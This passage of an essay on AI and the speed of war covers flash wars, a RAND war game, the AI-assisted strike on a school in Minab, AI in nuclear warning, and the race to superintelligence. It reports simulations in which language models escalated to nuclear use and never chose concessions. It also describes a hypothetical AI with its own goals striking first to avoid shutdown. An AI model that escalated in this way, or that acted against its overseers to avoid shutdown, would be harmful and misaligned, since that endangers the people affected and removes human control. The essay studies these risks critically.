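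Physical limits would keep most flash wars short, because boats run out of ammunition and armies can't occupy territory in seconds. Leaders would then have to decide whether to go on fighting, probably with sailors dead and no agreed account of who fired first. The main danger of a flash war may therefore be that it starts an ordinary one. Cyberattacks have fewer physical limits, and one that spread into nuclear command networks could look like preparation for a first strike.

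Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer, two German arms control specialists, think militaries should slow warfare down instead. They argued this briefly in *Speed Kills* (2016) and drew on the lessons of the Cold War to support it in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). The comparison is helpful because nuclear rivals also feared losing control of a fast exchange. It offers less hope for agreements, since finding out how quickly a rival's software will fire would be as hard as checking the settings of its warning system.

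### Fear of a quick defeat

The political scientist Michael Horowitz, who also worked on the surveys of automated nuclear threats, makes the version of the argument closest to Schelling's. In his article *When Speed Kills*, the subject of a talk in *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, he examines how autonomous weapons might affect arms races and the stability of deterrence. He focuses on how these weapons may fight faster and may leave people with less control over what they do.

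NTI's *Risky Business* reports Horowitz's warning that fighting at machine speed could help a country win sooner but could also make it lose sooner. A government that expects a war to last for months can recover from a bad first week by calling up reserves, asking allies for help and learning from its mistakes. A government that expects to lose in a day has no time for this. Its fear makes it want to deploy autonomous weapons in peacetime before its rival does, perhaps before testing them properly, and gives it a reason to attack first in a crisis.

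Schelling's threshold, P < 1 − h, shows how strong the second effect could be. Suppose that fast drone swarms raise h, the value of a surprise attack, from 0.5 to 0.8. The risk of attack that each side can tolerate then falls from 50 to 20 per cent. But if automated interceptors can stop most of the drones, h might fall to 0.3 and the tolerable risk would rise to 70 per cent. Speed makes pre-emption more tempting only when it helps the attacker more than the defender. Iron Dome and the Phalanx gun show that it can help the defender a great deal.

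Horowitz's argument convincingly explains why governments might rush, but it gives little support to the claim that they must let machines decide. A president who fears losing a war in a day can still spend a week in meetings before ordering a pre-emptive attack. Automation does not remove the fear either. If both sides automate and the first strike is still decisive, each has as much reason to strike first as before.

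The evidence that rivals are reacting to each other is mixed. In arguing that the United States should prepare, Work quoted Valery Gerasimov, the head of Russia's General Staff, as expecting fully robotic units that could fight independently. Horowitz's polling, described in Quillette, found in 2016 that Americans were significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they feared that others would. The polling covered the public rather than generals, but it fits the idea that rivals react to each other.

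But Work also thought that authoritarian governments would be drawn to full automation for a reason other than speed, their distrust of their own people. He noted that the Soviet Union had planned a completely automated system for finding and striking targets. If he was right, such a government would automate even if its rivals were slow, and American restraint would not delay it.

Kendall had a different explanation for the speed he feared. He said that an enemy who worried less about killing civilians could decide more quickly. An army could have that advantage without any AI. If a country tried to match it with better computers, most of its delay would come from checks it had chosen to keep.

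Scharre has criticised the phrase "AI arms race" because military spending on AI has been too small to fit the usual meaning of an arms race. But he sees a danger that rivals will race to shorten their reaction times and end up with forces that neither side is comfortable using.

### RAND's war game

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, used a war game to study how forces with autonomous systems might behave in a conventional crisis. The players commanded both crewed and uncrewed forces and could choose how much autonomy to give their systems. During the conflict, they changed the level of autonomy to show resolve and commitment.

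The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. Wong and colleagues also concluded that crewed forces may be better at deterring an opponent, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially when the other side is signaling that it wants to de-escalate.

The most interesting result is that players used autonomy as a signal, which gave them a reason to remove people that was unrelated to speed. It resembles throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken. A commander who switches a fleet to automatic to look determined also leaves both sides less time to stop an accidental clash. That danger remains even if the opponent cannot see the setting and so receives no warning.

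RAND called the work exploratory. A single game can show that this kind of escalation is possible, but not how often it would happen. People also had to decide in advance how the imaginary machines would behave. If the designers assume that machines respond quickly and forcefully, players will find it hard to avoid escalation, but a real navy might program its boats to back away.

### Decisions and everything else

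A faster decision wins a battle only if the decision was the main cause of delay. Suppose that a drone spots an enemy missile launcher. Staff take 20 minutes to confirm its position, an officer takes 10 to approve an attack, and the missile fired at it takes 50 to arrive. If software approved the attack instantly, the total would fall from 80 minutes to 70. If the launcher drives away after 15 minutes, the missile arrives too late in either case.

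Now suppose that software confirms the position at once and a missile is only two minutes away. The attack takes 12 minutes, 10 of them for the officer's approval. It still succeeds against a launcher that leaves after 15 minutes, but fails against one that leaves after eight. The best reply to people who say that decisions are a small part of war is that human approval takes up a larger share of the time as militaries speed up everything else. But approval time matters only when the total time is close to the deadline, and a shorter approval procedure or a closer missile might help as much as removing the officer.

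Eastern Ukraine, Work's example of the new speed of war, shows that quick attacks may have little effect on how long a war lasts. Artillery could target a commander within minutes in 2014 and 2015, yet the front line then hardly moved for seven years. The armies still had to take ground, bring up ammunition and replace their losses, and their governments had to decide what they were willing to risk. Scharre says that even the tens of thousands of drones later deployed in Ukraine were mostly remotely controlled.

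Earlier forecasts that humans would become obsolete in war have also proved wrong. When Adams was writing, a US Senate committee wanted a third of ground combat vehicles to operate without people on board within 15 years, and the Army fell far short. Herr (2015), in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, traces similar predictions back to the 1960s and thinks they were exaggerated. These failures are weak evidence about today's AI, which can do many things that the systems of 2001 could not, but they are better evidence about armies, which took much longer to change than the technologists expected.

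Some critics object to the emphasis on speed. The US Marine Corps manual *Warfighting*, quoted in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, says that a military decision is "not merely a mathematical computation" because it also requires the creativity to find a practical solution. Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* traces the pursuit of speed to an American military philosophy and argues that the resulting loss of resilience was a choice. The objection seems right for headquarters and planning staffs, which don't have to decide within seconds, but it is less convincing for a ship with a missile a kilometre away.

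It is harder to say how long people will add anything to a machine's decision. Work liked to cite a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters and chess programs. Kendall replied that Work might be right for now, but that nobody knew "how long it will be true". The best chess programs now gain little from a human partner. A machine has much less information in war than in chess, because the enemy hides its forces and lies about them. Even so, an argument for human control that depends on people being better at tactics will probably get weaker every year.

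### Rules before the battle

People can also keep control by making their decisions earlier. General David Perkins, who ran the US Army's training and doctrine, answered Kendall that an artillery shell is autonomous once it leaves the gun, and the crew can't stop it if a school bus drives into its path. The Army deals with this by studying where civilians are likely to be and setting rules before anyone fires, and Perkins thought it could do the same for robots.

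Militaries already use weapons that work this way. CNAS (2021) describes guided munitions that fly to a group of targets an operator has chosen and release smaller munitions, each of which picks one target from the group. The operator has already decided what to attack, so the weapon selects only which vehicle to hit first.

A commander could set similar limits for a drone swarm. For example, the drones might be allowed to attack only armoured vehicles, inside a square ten kilometres across, for 40 minutes, and to fire no more than 30 shots. Within those limits they could react as quickly as their computers allow. If both sides capped their shots, the caps would also limit a flash war, because an exchange that doubles every second would soon use up the permitted shots, and both sides would have to stop and ask for permission to continue.

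Rules made in advance may not fit the situation, as the Patriot missile system's rules did not in Iraq in 2003. The school bus is a smaller example of the same problem, since the people who wrote the rules did not know it was coming. Most facts will still be true after forty minutes, but not after four months. A rival might also set looser limits, but it would gain an advantage only in the cases that the stricter limits rule out.

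Quillette's article makes the bolder claim that the person who installs rules in advance really makes the decision. That may settle who is to blame, but it doesn't help that person stop an attack that turns out to be a mistake.

### A thousand targets in a day

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the largest test so far of using AI to choose targets. American forces used Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and suggests targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

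Iranian computers did not force the attackers to move at that pace. The attackers chose the day the war began, so they could prepare their target list beforehand. If checking a target takes an analyst four hours, 50 analysts working 40-hour weeks can check 1,000 targets in two weeks. AI would make this cheaper, and it would help more with targets that appeared after the fighting started.

There were still military reasons to hurry once the attack began. Missile launchers can move or fire, and commanders can hide, so an attacker gains by hitting as many as possible before the other side responds. But this is the advantage of surprise, which Schelling called h. American officers were trying to exploit it, and they were not at risk of losing their own forces to an opponent who decided faster. They had a strong reason to strike truck-mounted launchers quickly, but very little reason to rush a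 strike on a building.

One of the buildings was the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds on the first day of the war. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports more than 150 deaths, at least 123 of them children. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026).

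A Bloomberg investigation in September, which cited officials involved in an internal Pentagon review, gives the fullest account of the causes. According to Erfan's summary, the officials blamed old intelligence and satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan's newsletter is openly hostile to the Trump administration, and its headline goes further than the findings, in which AI is one cause among several. EconoTimes reports that, according to Bloomberg, Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

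Others have defended the system or stressed the human role in the decision. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

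The Pentagon could settle some of this but has not published its findings. Stewart and Ali reported in July that lawmakers had demanded their release (*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the military also delayed a separate intelligence review. President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike. According to PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike on Minab* (2026), American officials knew within hours that their own forces were responsible. PressTV is Iranian state media, but it attributes this claim to officials in the Pentagon's investigation.

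Bloomberg's account and Petraeus's belief can both be true. If Maven recommended the site and an officer approved it, a human was in the loop but did not prevent the strike. One possible reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over better evidence or one's own judgement. Another is that the officer saw the same outdated records as the software and had nothing better to check them against. A Ukrainian drone developer interviewed for *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) saw the strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. In April, ARI had argued that the spread of modern AI into many more kinds of military work was a more urgent problem than weapons that fire without any supervision.

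A better AI model, or an analyst with a few hours to spare, might have noticed that the records were old or that the images showed a school. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven was doing work that used to take analysts hours. A Tomahawk flies at about the speed of an airliner, so saving a few minutes on the decision would have made little difference to when the missiles arrived. Because the building could not move, someone could have checked what it was at any time before the war began.

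## AI in nuclear warning and command

Officers who receive a warning of nuclear attack have to decide quickly, which was not true of the decision about the school in Minab. They face the danger Schelling wrote about, a first strike that destroys the means to reply. AI could change that danger by detecting attacks sooner or more reliably, by speeding up conventional wars that threaten nuclear command systems, or by helping an enemy find the submarines and mobile missiles that make it safe to wait.

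Most of this is still a forecast. Horowitz (2026), who was a Pentagon official responsible for emerging military technology from 2022 to 2024, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that armed forces have put too little AI into nuclear systems for anyone to measure its effect. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* expects AI to enter these systems over the next decade.

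### Detecting an attack

A warning system based on machine learning would learn from examples what a missile launch looks like in satellite and radar data. Missile tests and space launches supply some real examples, but no country has recorded a large nuclear attack, so engineers would have to simulate one. Horowitz warns that the software could make unpredictable errors in situations the simulations had left out, and that an enemy could feed it false data.

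If the software worked, it would make surprise harder and so lower the reward for striking first. It could also give leaders more time. Under the American timetable for an attack by land-based missiles, the president had about eight minutes to decide, because the briefing began at minute 15, when radar started to confirm the attack. If software could interpret the satellite data well enough for the briefing to begin at minute 12, the president would have eleven minutes, and the radar report would still arrive before the decision. Software could not make that report arrive sooner, because a ground radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon.

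Three more minutes to decide would help, but governments might not use them to think. In Schelling's warning model, halving false alarms helped less than it should have, because each side responded partly by acting on weaker evidence. A government could likewise use faster software to launch sooner. It might also put fewer officers on watch, which worries Horowitz because one of those removed might have recognized a false alarm, as Petrov did.

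### Attacks on nuclear command

Leaders may fear losing a fast conventional war before they can think properly about their nuclear weapons. Horowitz thinks this fear could push them towards launch on warning or giving commanders advance authority to fire. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), adds that AI-enabled conventional weapons could attack the nuclear command system. Even countries without nuclear weapons might acquire these conventional weapons.

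The ability to block an enemy's launch orders would raise the reward for striking first. The attacker could prevent retaliation without destroying any missiles, and a defender that expected such an attack would want to fire while it could still give orders.

Horowitz also gives reasons for doubt. Nuclear war plans already allow for conventional defeat, and a country that loses 300 tanks in a day still has its nuclear-armed submarines. The danger is greater where conventional and nuclear forces share satellites and communications, because an enemy trying to cut off communications with the tanks might also cut off the submarines. That would be dangerous however fast decisions were made, and separate networks would do more to prevent it than faster decisions would.

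### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Better surveillance would most directly raise the reward for striking first, because it threatens the forces that let a country absorb an attack and still retaliate. Drones could follow truck-mounted missile launchers while software combined their images with other intelligence almost instantly. Seabed sensors could detect submarines passing through narrow waters, such as the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that an attacker who combined such tracking with accurate conventional weapons might destroy nuclear forces without using a nuclear weapon.

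Horowitz doubts that hitting mobile launchers will be easy. An attacker has to send each launcher's position to a weapon, which then has to reach it. If that takes 20 minutes and the launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere within 13 kilometres of where a drone saw it, a circle of about 550 square kilometres. The attacker therefore has to keep watching the launcher and steer the weapon in flight, while the defender hides the launcher and uses decoys.

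The attacker also has to destroy nearly all the launchers at once. Suppose a country has 100 and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each. On average five survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 is less than 1 per cent. With a 99 per cent chance against each, that rises to 37 per cent, which a desperate government might accept. These figures assume that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. An attacker who had broken into the network that reports every launcher's position might do much better, until the defender changed the network.

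Drones at sea would be small and have limited power, and communicating under water is difficult. Horowitz thinks that following even British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known narrow waters, would take an impractical number of sensors.

He admits that faster technical progress would weaken these doubts. He cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected an algorithm to need about 45 years to do mathematical research by itself. AI did so within ten years, which greatly weakens his doubts about software but has less effect on those about batteries and seawater.

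Tracking an enemy's submarines could do harm even if the attacker never trusts the tracking enough to act on it. A government that suspects an enemy can track its submarines has a reason to put its other missiles on hair-trigger alert, even if the suspicion is wrong.

### Which governments would automate

Horowitz's main claim is that governments confident in their second-strike capability have little reason to use AI dangerously, while insecure governments do have a reason. As in the calculation for Perimeter, a leader who expects to still be able to retaliate after waiting should demand much stronger evidence before launching. A fast but unreliable warning system is therefore of little use to that leader, but it may tempt a leader whose forces would probably not survive an attack.

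He adds that armed forces want their weapons to work and leaders dislike limiting their own options. Many predictions of disaster depend on governments ignoring both concerns. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who commanded the US Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, insisted on a crew for the new B-21 bomber because it would carry nuclear weapons.

Russia has shown more interest than the United States in uncrewed nuclear weapons, including the Poseidon torpedo. Horowitz links this to Russia's belief that its conventional forces are weaker than America's, and that it must therefore rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. He expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting than the United States does. An uncrewed submarine that stayed at sea for months could make a small nuclear force safer, but there would be no crew aboard to notice a mistake.

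The claim that insecure states are more likely to automate is plausible, but Russia and North Korea are weak evidence for it. Russia has many submarines and mobile missiles, so its insecurity is partly a matter of its leaders' perceptions, which outsiders judge partly from the weapons they build. Horowitz, like Work, also thinks that autocrats may automate because they distrust their own people, and Russia and North Korea fit both explanations. An autocracy that felt secure would be a better test, and China may become one as its arsenal grows.

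Insecure governments also have other options. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) writes that the United States, China and Russia are upgrading their arsenals and seeking to deploy more weapons because each sees gaps in its deterrent. This is expensive and alarming, but it leaves the launch decision with people. AI has also not made people slower relative to missiles, since a ballistic missile takes as long to arrive as it did in 1980. Of the four conditions, AI is most likely to change exposure.

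If Horowitz is right, a country that can track an opponent's nuclear launchers has a reason to limit that tracking. Better American tracking of North Korean launchers, for example, would make North Korea less confident in its ability to retaliate, and so more likely to automate its forces in ways that could lead to an accidental launch at the United States. Schelling found a similar case in which the steadier side benefited from giving up its ability to launch a surprise attack.

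### Overconfidence, distrust and calibration

Horowitz expects trust in military AI to pass through three stages.

1. **Overconfidence.** People think the technology works better than it does, like drivers who follow a phone's directions off a bridge. A military might believe too many of its warnings, or take risks in a crisis because it overrates its tracking of enemy submarines.
2. **Distrust.** The technology improves, but accidents and disappointments have made people wary. In the American Civil War, Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles when better ones were available. A warning crew might similarly ignore software that had correctly spotted a false alarm.
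3. **Calibration.** With experience, people trust the technology about as much as it deserves.

The danger is greatest when enthusiastic users put a system into service before engineers have fixed its faults. Either faster or slower progress could therefore be safer, since very good software makes fewer mistakes and very poor software stays in the laboratory. Horowitz doesn't claim that every technology follows this pattern, and he thinks a little too much distrust may be useful in a warning centre.

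His scheme gives no dates, and the stages may not come in order. Crews need time to learn a system's weaknesses, and a major software update every few months could return them to the first stage each time.

### When the screen is usually right

Automation bias is the form of overconfidence that matters most, because an officer who always accepts the computer's answer can't catch its mistakes. Horowitz cites an experiment by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, who gave some people a very reliable but imperfect computer aid for a monitoring task. People without the aid did better. Those who had it missed events it failed to point out, and followed its wrong advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Horowitz's military example is the Patriot shootings of 2003.

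This bias is especially hard to avoid in nuclear warning because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a system never misses an attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in 100,000, then 100,000 days will produce, on average, roughly 100 false alarms and one real attack. Only about 1 per cent of alarms are real, even though the system is right on 99.9 per cent of days. If a severe crisis raises the daily chance of attack to one in 100, about 91 per cent of the same system's alarms are real.

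The officer therefore has to combine the computer's report with a judgement about politics, as Petrov did when he doubted that a war would begin with a few missiles. Horowitz recommends teaching operators how their software fails. He and Lauren Kahn found that people who know only a little about AI tend to trust it too much, while those who know more are less prone to automation bias.

### AI among the advisers

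The Pentagon is not rushing to put AI into nuclear operations, according to Scharre and Depp's *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), which reassesses an article they wrote in 2024. Some work continues, such as protecting nuclear command networks from hackers, but the department is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, other operations and office work. Horowitz would expect this of a country with secure submarines, although the department, which has just used AI in a war with Iran, may simply have more urgent work.

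AI can still influence a nuclear decision from outside the nuclear command system, because the staff who brief a president may use it. Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, thinks that reducing human involvement in launch decisions would probably do more harm than good. But in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) wants the military to use language models to understand how a conflict might escalate. How these models behave in a simulated crisis therefore matters even if they never control a weapon.

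### Payne's simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against itself. Every turn, both sides assessed the crisis, predicted the other's move, announced an intention, and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Random accidents sometimes made a nuclear action more extreme than the model had chosen.

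Payne reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for military targets, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened the other's cities.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached tactical nuclear use or beyond | 86% of games | 64% | 79% |
| Reached threats against cities or beyond | 64% | 36% | 29% |
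| Reached all-out nuclear war | Never | Twice, both by accident | Once, by choice |
| Games won against other models, no deadline | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Games won against other models, with a deadline | 33% | 75% | 38% |

Powell's argument that a crisis can stay stable despite a first-strike advantage depends on governments being able to give way. The models never chose any of the eight actions that involved giving something up, even when they were losing. After one side took a nuclear action, the other became less aggressive only a quarter of the time.

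Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behaviour sharply. It escalated to tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one game it held back for 18 turns and then chose a series of nuclear strikes, which the accident rule turned into all-out war.

Payne's deadlines limited the number of turns, but the models had as much time to think on the last turn as on the first, so the deadlines did not test the argument about speed. On the last turn, however, the losing side had no later chance to recover. The side that escalated further in a turn generally gained territory, and territory decided the winner, so a model that was behind at the deadline lost if it showed restraint. Payne acknowledges another problem, that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios from the games without them.

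In one of those scenarios, which was about fear of a first strike, both players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate, and that failing to act first meant certain destruction. Schelling wanted to know whether fear could grow until two sides attacked, but these instructions gave both players a reason to attack from the start. Even so, in one game Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack, and it chose to de-escalate.

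The 95 per cent figure attracted much press attention. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that fears of AI starting a nuclear war distract people from more realistic threats. The figure is a share of games, not of decisions. It also counts everything from a tactical strike upwards on Payne's scale, which places threats to destroy cities above tactical strikes, so some of the "use" may have been only a threat.

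### The same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) asked eight language models to recommend an action in 151 situations written by specialists, 76 of them crises that might escalate. In a crisis, the model could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use either conventional or nuclear force. The researchers put real countries in the decision-maker's place and asked every question five times with the options in a new order, which produced about 380,000 answers.

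The models looked much more restrained here. None recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2 per cent of its answers about crises, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were more common. Threats and use together made up between 8 and 23 per cent of answers, with the lowest share from ERNIE and the highest from GLM, both Chinese models.

Part of the gap between the two studies comes from the number of choices made. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so the two sides together made about 31 choices per game. If each choice carried a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include nuclear use at least once. The rest of the gap could come from the different models, from rules that rewarded escalation, or from the way one side's aggression provoked the other. This last effect is the closest to Schelling's example of the nervous men, and a single question cannot test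 for it.

The benchmark's more useful finding is that the answers were unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once could not know that asking again might remove the nuclear threat from the briefing.

The models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of the time) than when advising the United States (10 per cent). Some of this difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear policies, and Jensen and colleagues do not call it bias. Sentences describing a threat to the state's survival and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike made three models more likely to choose a nuclear option, by between 4 and 8 percentage points. GPT-5.2's rate rose by only 4 points,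 although its behaviour had changed greatly under Payne's deadlines.

Neither study shows how likely a government is to use nuclear weapons, because the models had no cities to lose and no generals who might object. Jensen and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so they cannot say whether experts would have been calmer or more consistent. When allowed to reject all the options in a sample of the crisis questions, the models did so 19 per cent of the time. Newer models have since replaced many of those in both studies.

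The tests are better at showing what not to assume about a model. For example, a buyer who had seen GPT-5.2 only in Payne's open-ended games would have thought it was reliably cautious.

### Promises of human control

The Pentagon made the broadest American promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. In the passage Horowitz quotes, it promises to keep a person in the loop at every essential step in "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Because of the word "informing", the promise seems to cover warning and advice as well as the launch itself. But the person in the loop may still accept whatever the screen shows.

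In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call this a valuable first step but think much work remains. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having promised human control in some form, with Israel and North Korea the exceptions. "In some form" is a broad standard here, since the seven include Russia, which Schwartz and Horowitz chose for their surveys partly because it had made no public pledge.

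President Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in a television interview on 20 November that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. According to Catherine Thorbecke, writing in December, China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

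Bessent's version covers far more than nuclear weapons, but "involved" is a weaker word than "control". A strict reading would forbid a warship's gun from firing by itself at an incoming missile. If an officer counts as involved because he switched the gun on, then a leader who switched on a system like Perimeter would also count.

### What an inspector could see

Nobody could fully verify these promises. An inspector could watch a missile crew turn its keys, but could not see whether software had written the order or whether anyone questioned the software's warnings. Engineers could also change the software the day after the visit. Schelling described the same difficulty with inspecting how nervously a country would react in an emergency. Perimeter is a discouraging precedent, since experts still disagree, more than thirty years after the Cold War, about how automatic it was.

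Horowitz also warns that inspections might reveal military secrets or help a rival make its own AI more reliable. Governments that fear a sudden attack on their leaders may refuse to give up an automatic trigger, so the promises are easiest to obtain from countries that have little reason to want one.

He still thinks modest agreements are worth having. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to stop encounters between their ships from escalating, which slightly reduced the risk of an accidental conflict. A similar agreement for autonomous systems could encourage countries to tell each other about accidents, at least in peacetime. The United States and China may already have a way to do this, because Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

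A government's temptation to break a promise not to automate depends on why it wants automation. An automatic threat can frighten enemies only if they know about it, but a government that only wants to reassure itself, as Soviet leaders may have with Perimeter, can make the promise and keep the system secret.

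## The race to build advanced AI

A government can promise never to automate its nuclear weapons and still feel it must build more capable AI before its rivals do. Many writers think this rivalry will itself make people give up control, for one of two reasons. Some think a lead in AI could be decisive, so each side will hurry and may attack the other's work. Others expect no attack, but think firms and states that leave decisions to people will slowly lose to those that let machines decide.

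### A lead worth fighting over

Superintelligence is AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that if only one country had it, that country might gain a "strategic monopoly" on power. That country might, for example, locate every enemy submarine or build a missile defence that no retaliation could get through.

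They think such a lead could open quickly once AI does AI research by itself. In their illustration, a developer makes 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year, and a rival six months behind would lack five years of progress at the old pace.

People would slow this process down. Hendrycks and colleagues call thorough human review a final backstop, but one that works by "capping machine speed at human speed". Suppose AI researchers finish a round of improvements in two days and people need five days to check it. A laboratory that checks every round completes 52 a year, while one that checks nothing completes about 180. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match the most competent people at most intellectual tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of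 an AI Race* similarly describes building it without regard for safety as "faster and easier" than building it safely.

The argument has five premises.

1. A large enough lead in AI would let one country dominate the others.
2. A country could gain that lead before its rivals caught up or stopped it.
3. Each government thinks a rival may try.
4. Safety takes time, so a careful developer will probably finish later.
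5. Leaders would rather risk losing control of AI than lose to a rival.

The fifth premise explains why people would give up control. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and fear that officials might accept a risk of 10 per cent or more. Suppose a government values winning at 100, coming second at 80 and losing control of AI at 0, and believes that if it races it will win unless it loses control. It should race rather than settle for second place if it puts the risk of losing control below 20 per cent. If it values coming second at only 20, it should race at any risk below 80 per cent. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

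Leaders in this position would have time to think, so they would be taking a gamble rather than handing a decision to a machine because no person could make it quickly enough. Human delay does matter in the laboratory, where checking slows the research, but a developer could recover most of the lost speed by checking only every tenth round.

### Sabotage before the finish

A government that expects a rival to win the race might try to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe possible attacks that escalate from spying and secret tampering with an AI's training to open cyberattacks and then missile strikes on data centres. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which no country tries for a monopoly because each expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

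These attacks would be preventive, as are the precedents cited for them. In the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell had earlier proposed attacking the Soviet Union before it grew stronger. The reassurance that would calm Schelling's players would therefore do little to prevent such attacks.

MAIM also reverses the usual advice about stability. Wohlstetter wanted weapons that could survive an attack, so that nobody would gain by striking early. Hendrycks and colleagues want the largest AI projects to remain easy to sabotage, and suggest that countries agree not to fortify them. They compare this to the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences, which kept each superpower open to the other's retaliation. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the treaty protected each side's ability to hit back, whereas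 a vulnerable data centre gives rivals a reason to attack before the project is finished.

The threat of sabotage could produce a spiral. Suppose an AI project needs twelve months and a rival plans to sabotage it in the tenth. If the builders find out, they might skip three months of safety tests and finish in nine. The rival would then have to act by the eighth month, which gives the builders a reason to cut more tests or hide the work. Each side's haste makes the other hurry more, as in Schelling's warning model, although people on both sides still have months to discuss what to do.

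There are good reasons to doubt that the race would lead to war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that cyberattacks may not do enough damage, and that the two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine either starting a war over computer research that looks harmless. The risk would be greater if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself.

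The same paper describes a conflict much closer to Schelling's, between people and an AI with its own goals. People might fear that the AI was about to gain the upper hand, and the AI might expect them to shut it down. Each could then have a reason to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate, and a slow human decision might be fatal. But this conflict begins only after somebody has built an AI with the ability and a reason to resist, so it cannot explain why governments would race to build one.

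### Would the lead be decisive?

The political scientist James Fearon doubts the first premise. In his chapter in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, he argues that even a country with superintelligence could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Disarming the rival would require an enormous number of things to go right at once, in an operation that nobody could rehearse. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its command system from outside networks. If the attacker's missile defences became perfect, the rival could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities.

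Fearon also objects to assuming that superintelligence can do anything the laws of physics allow, because every defence then fails by assumption and there is nothing left to discuss. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* replies that a threat can be hard to conceive of, as viruses once were, without being improbable. This is a fair warning against complacency, but it gives no reason to think that a disarming strike would work. Fearon's case is strongest for the next several years, when a country with brilliant plans for weapons would still need factories to build them.

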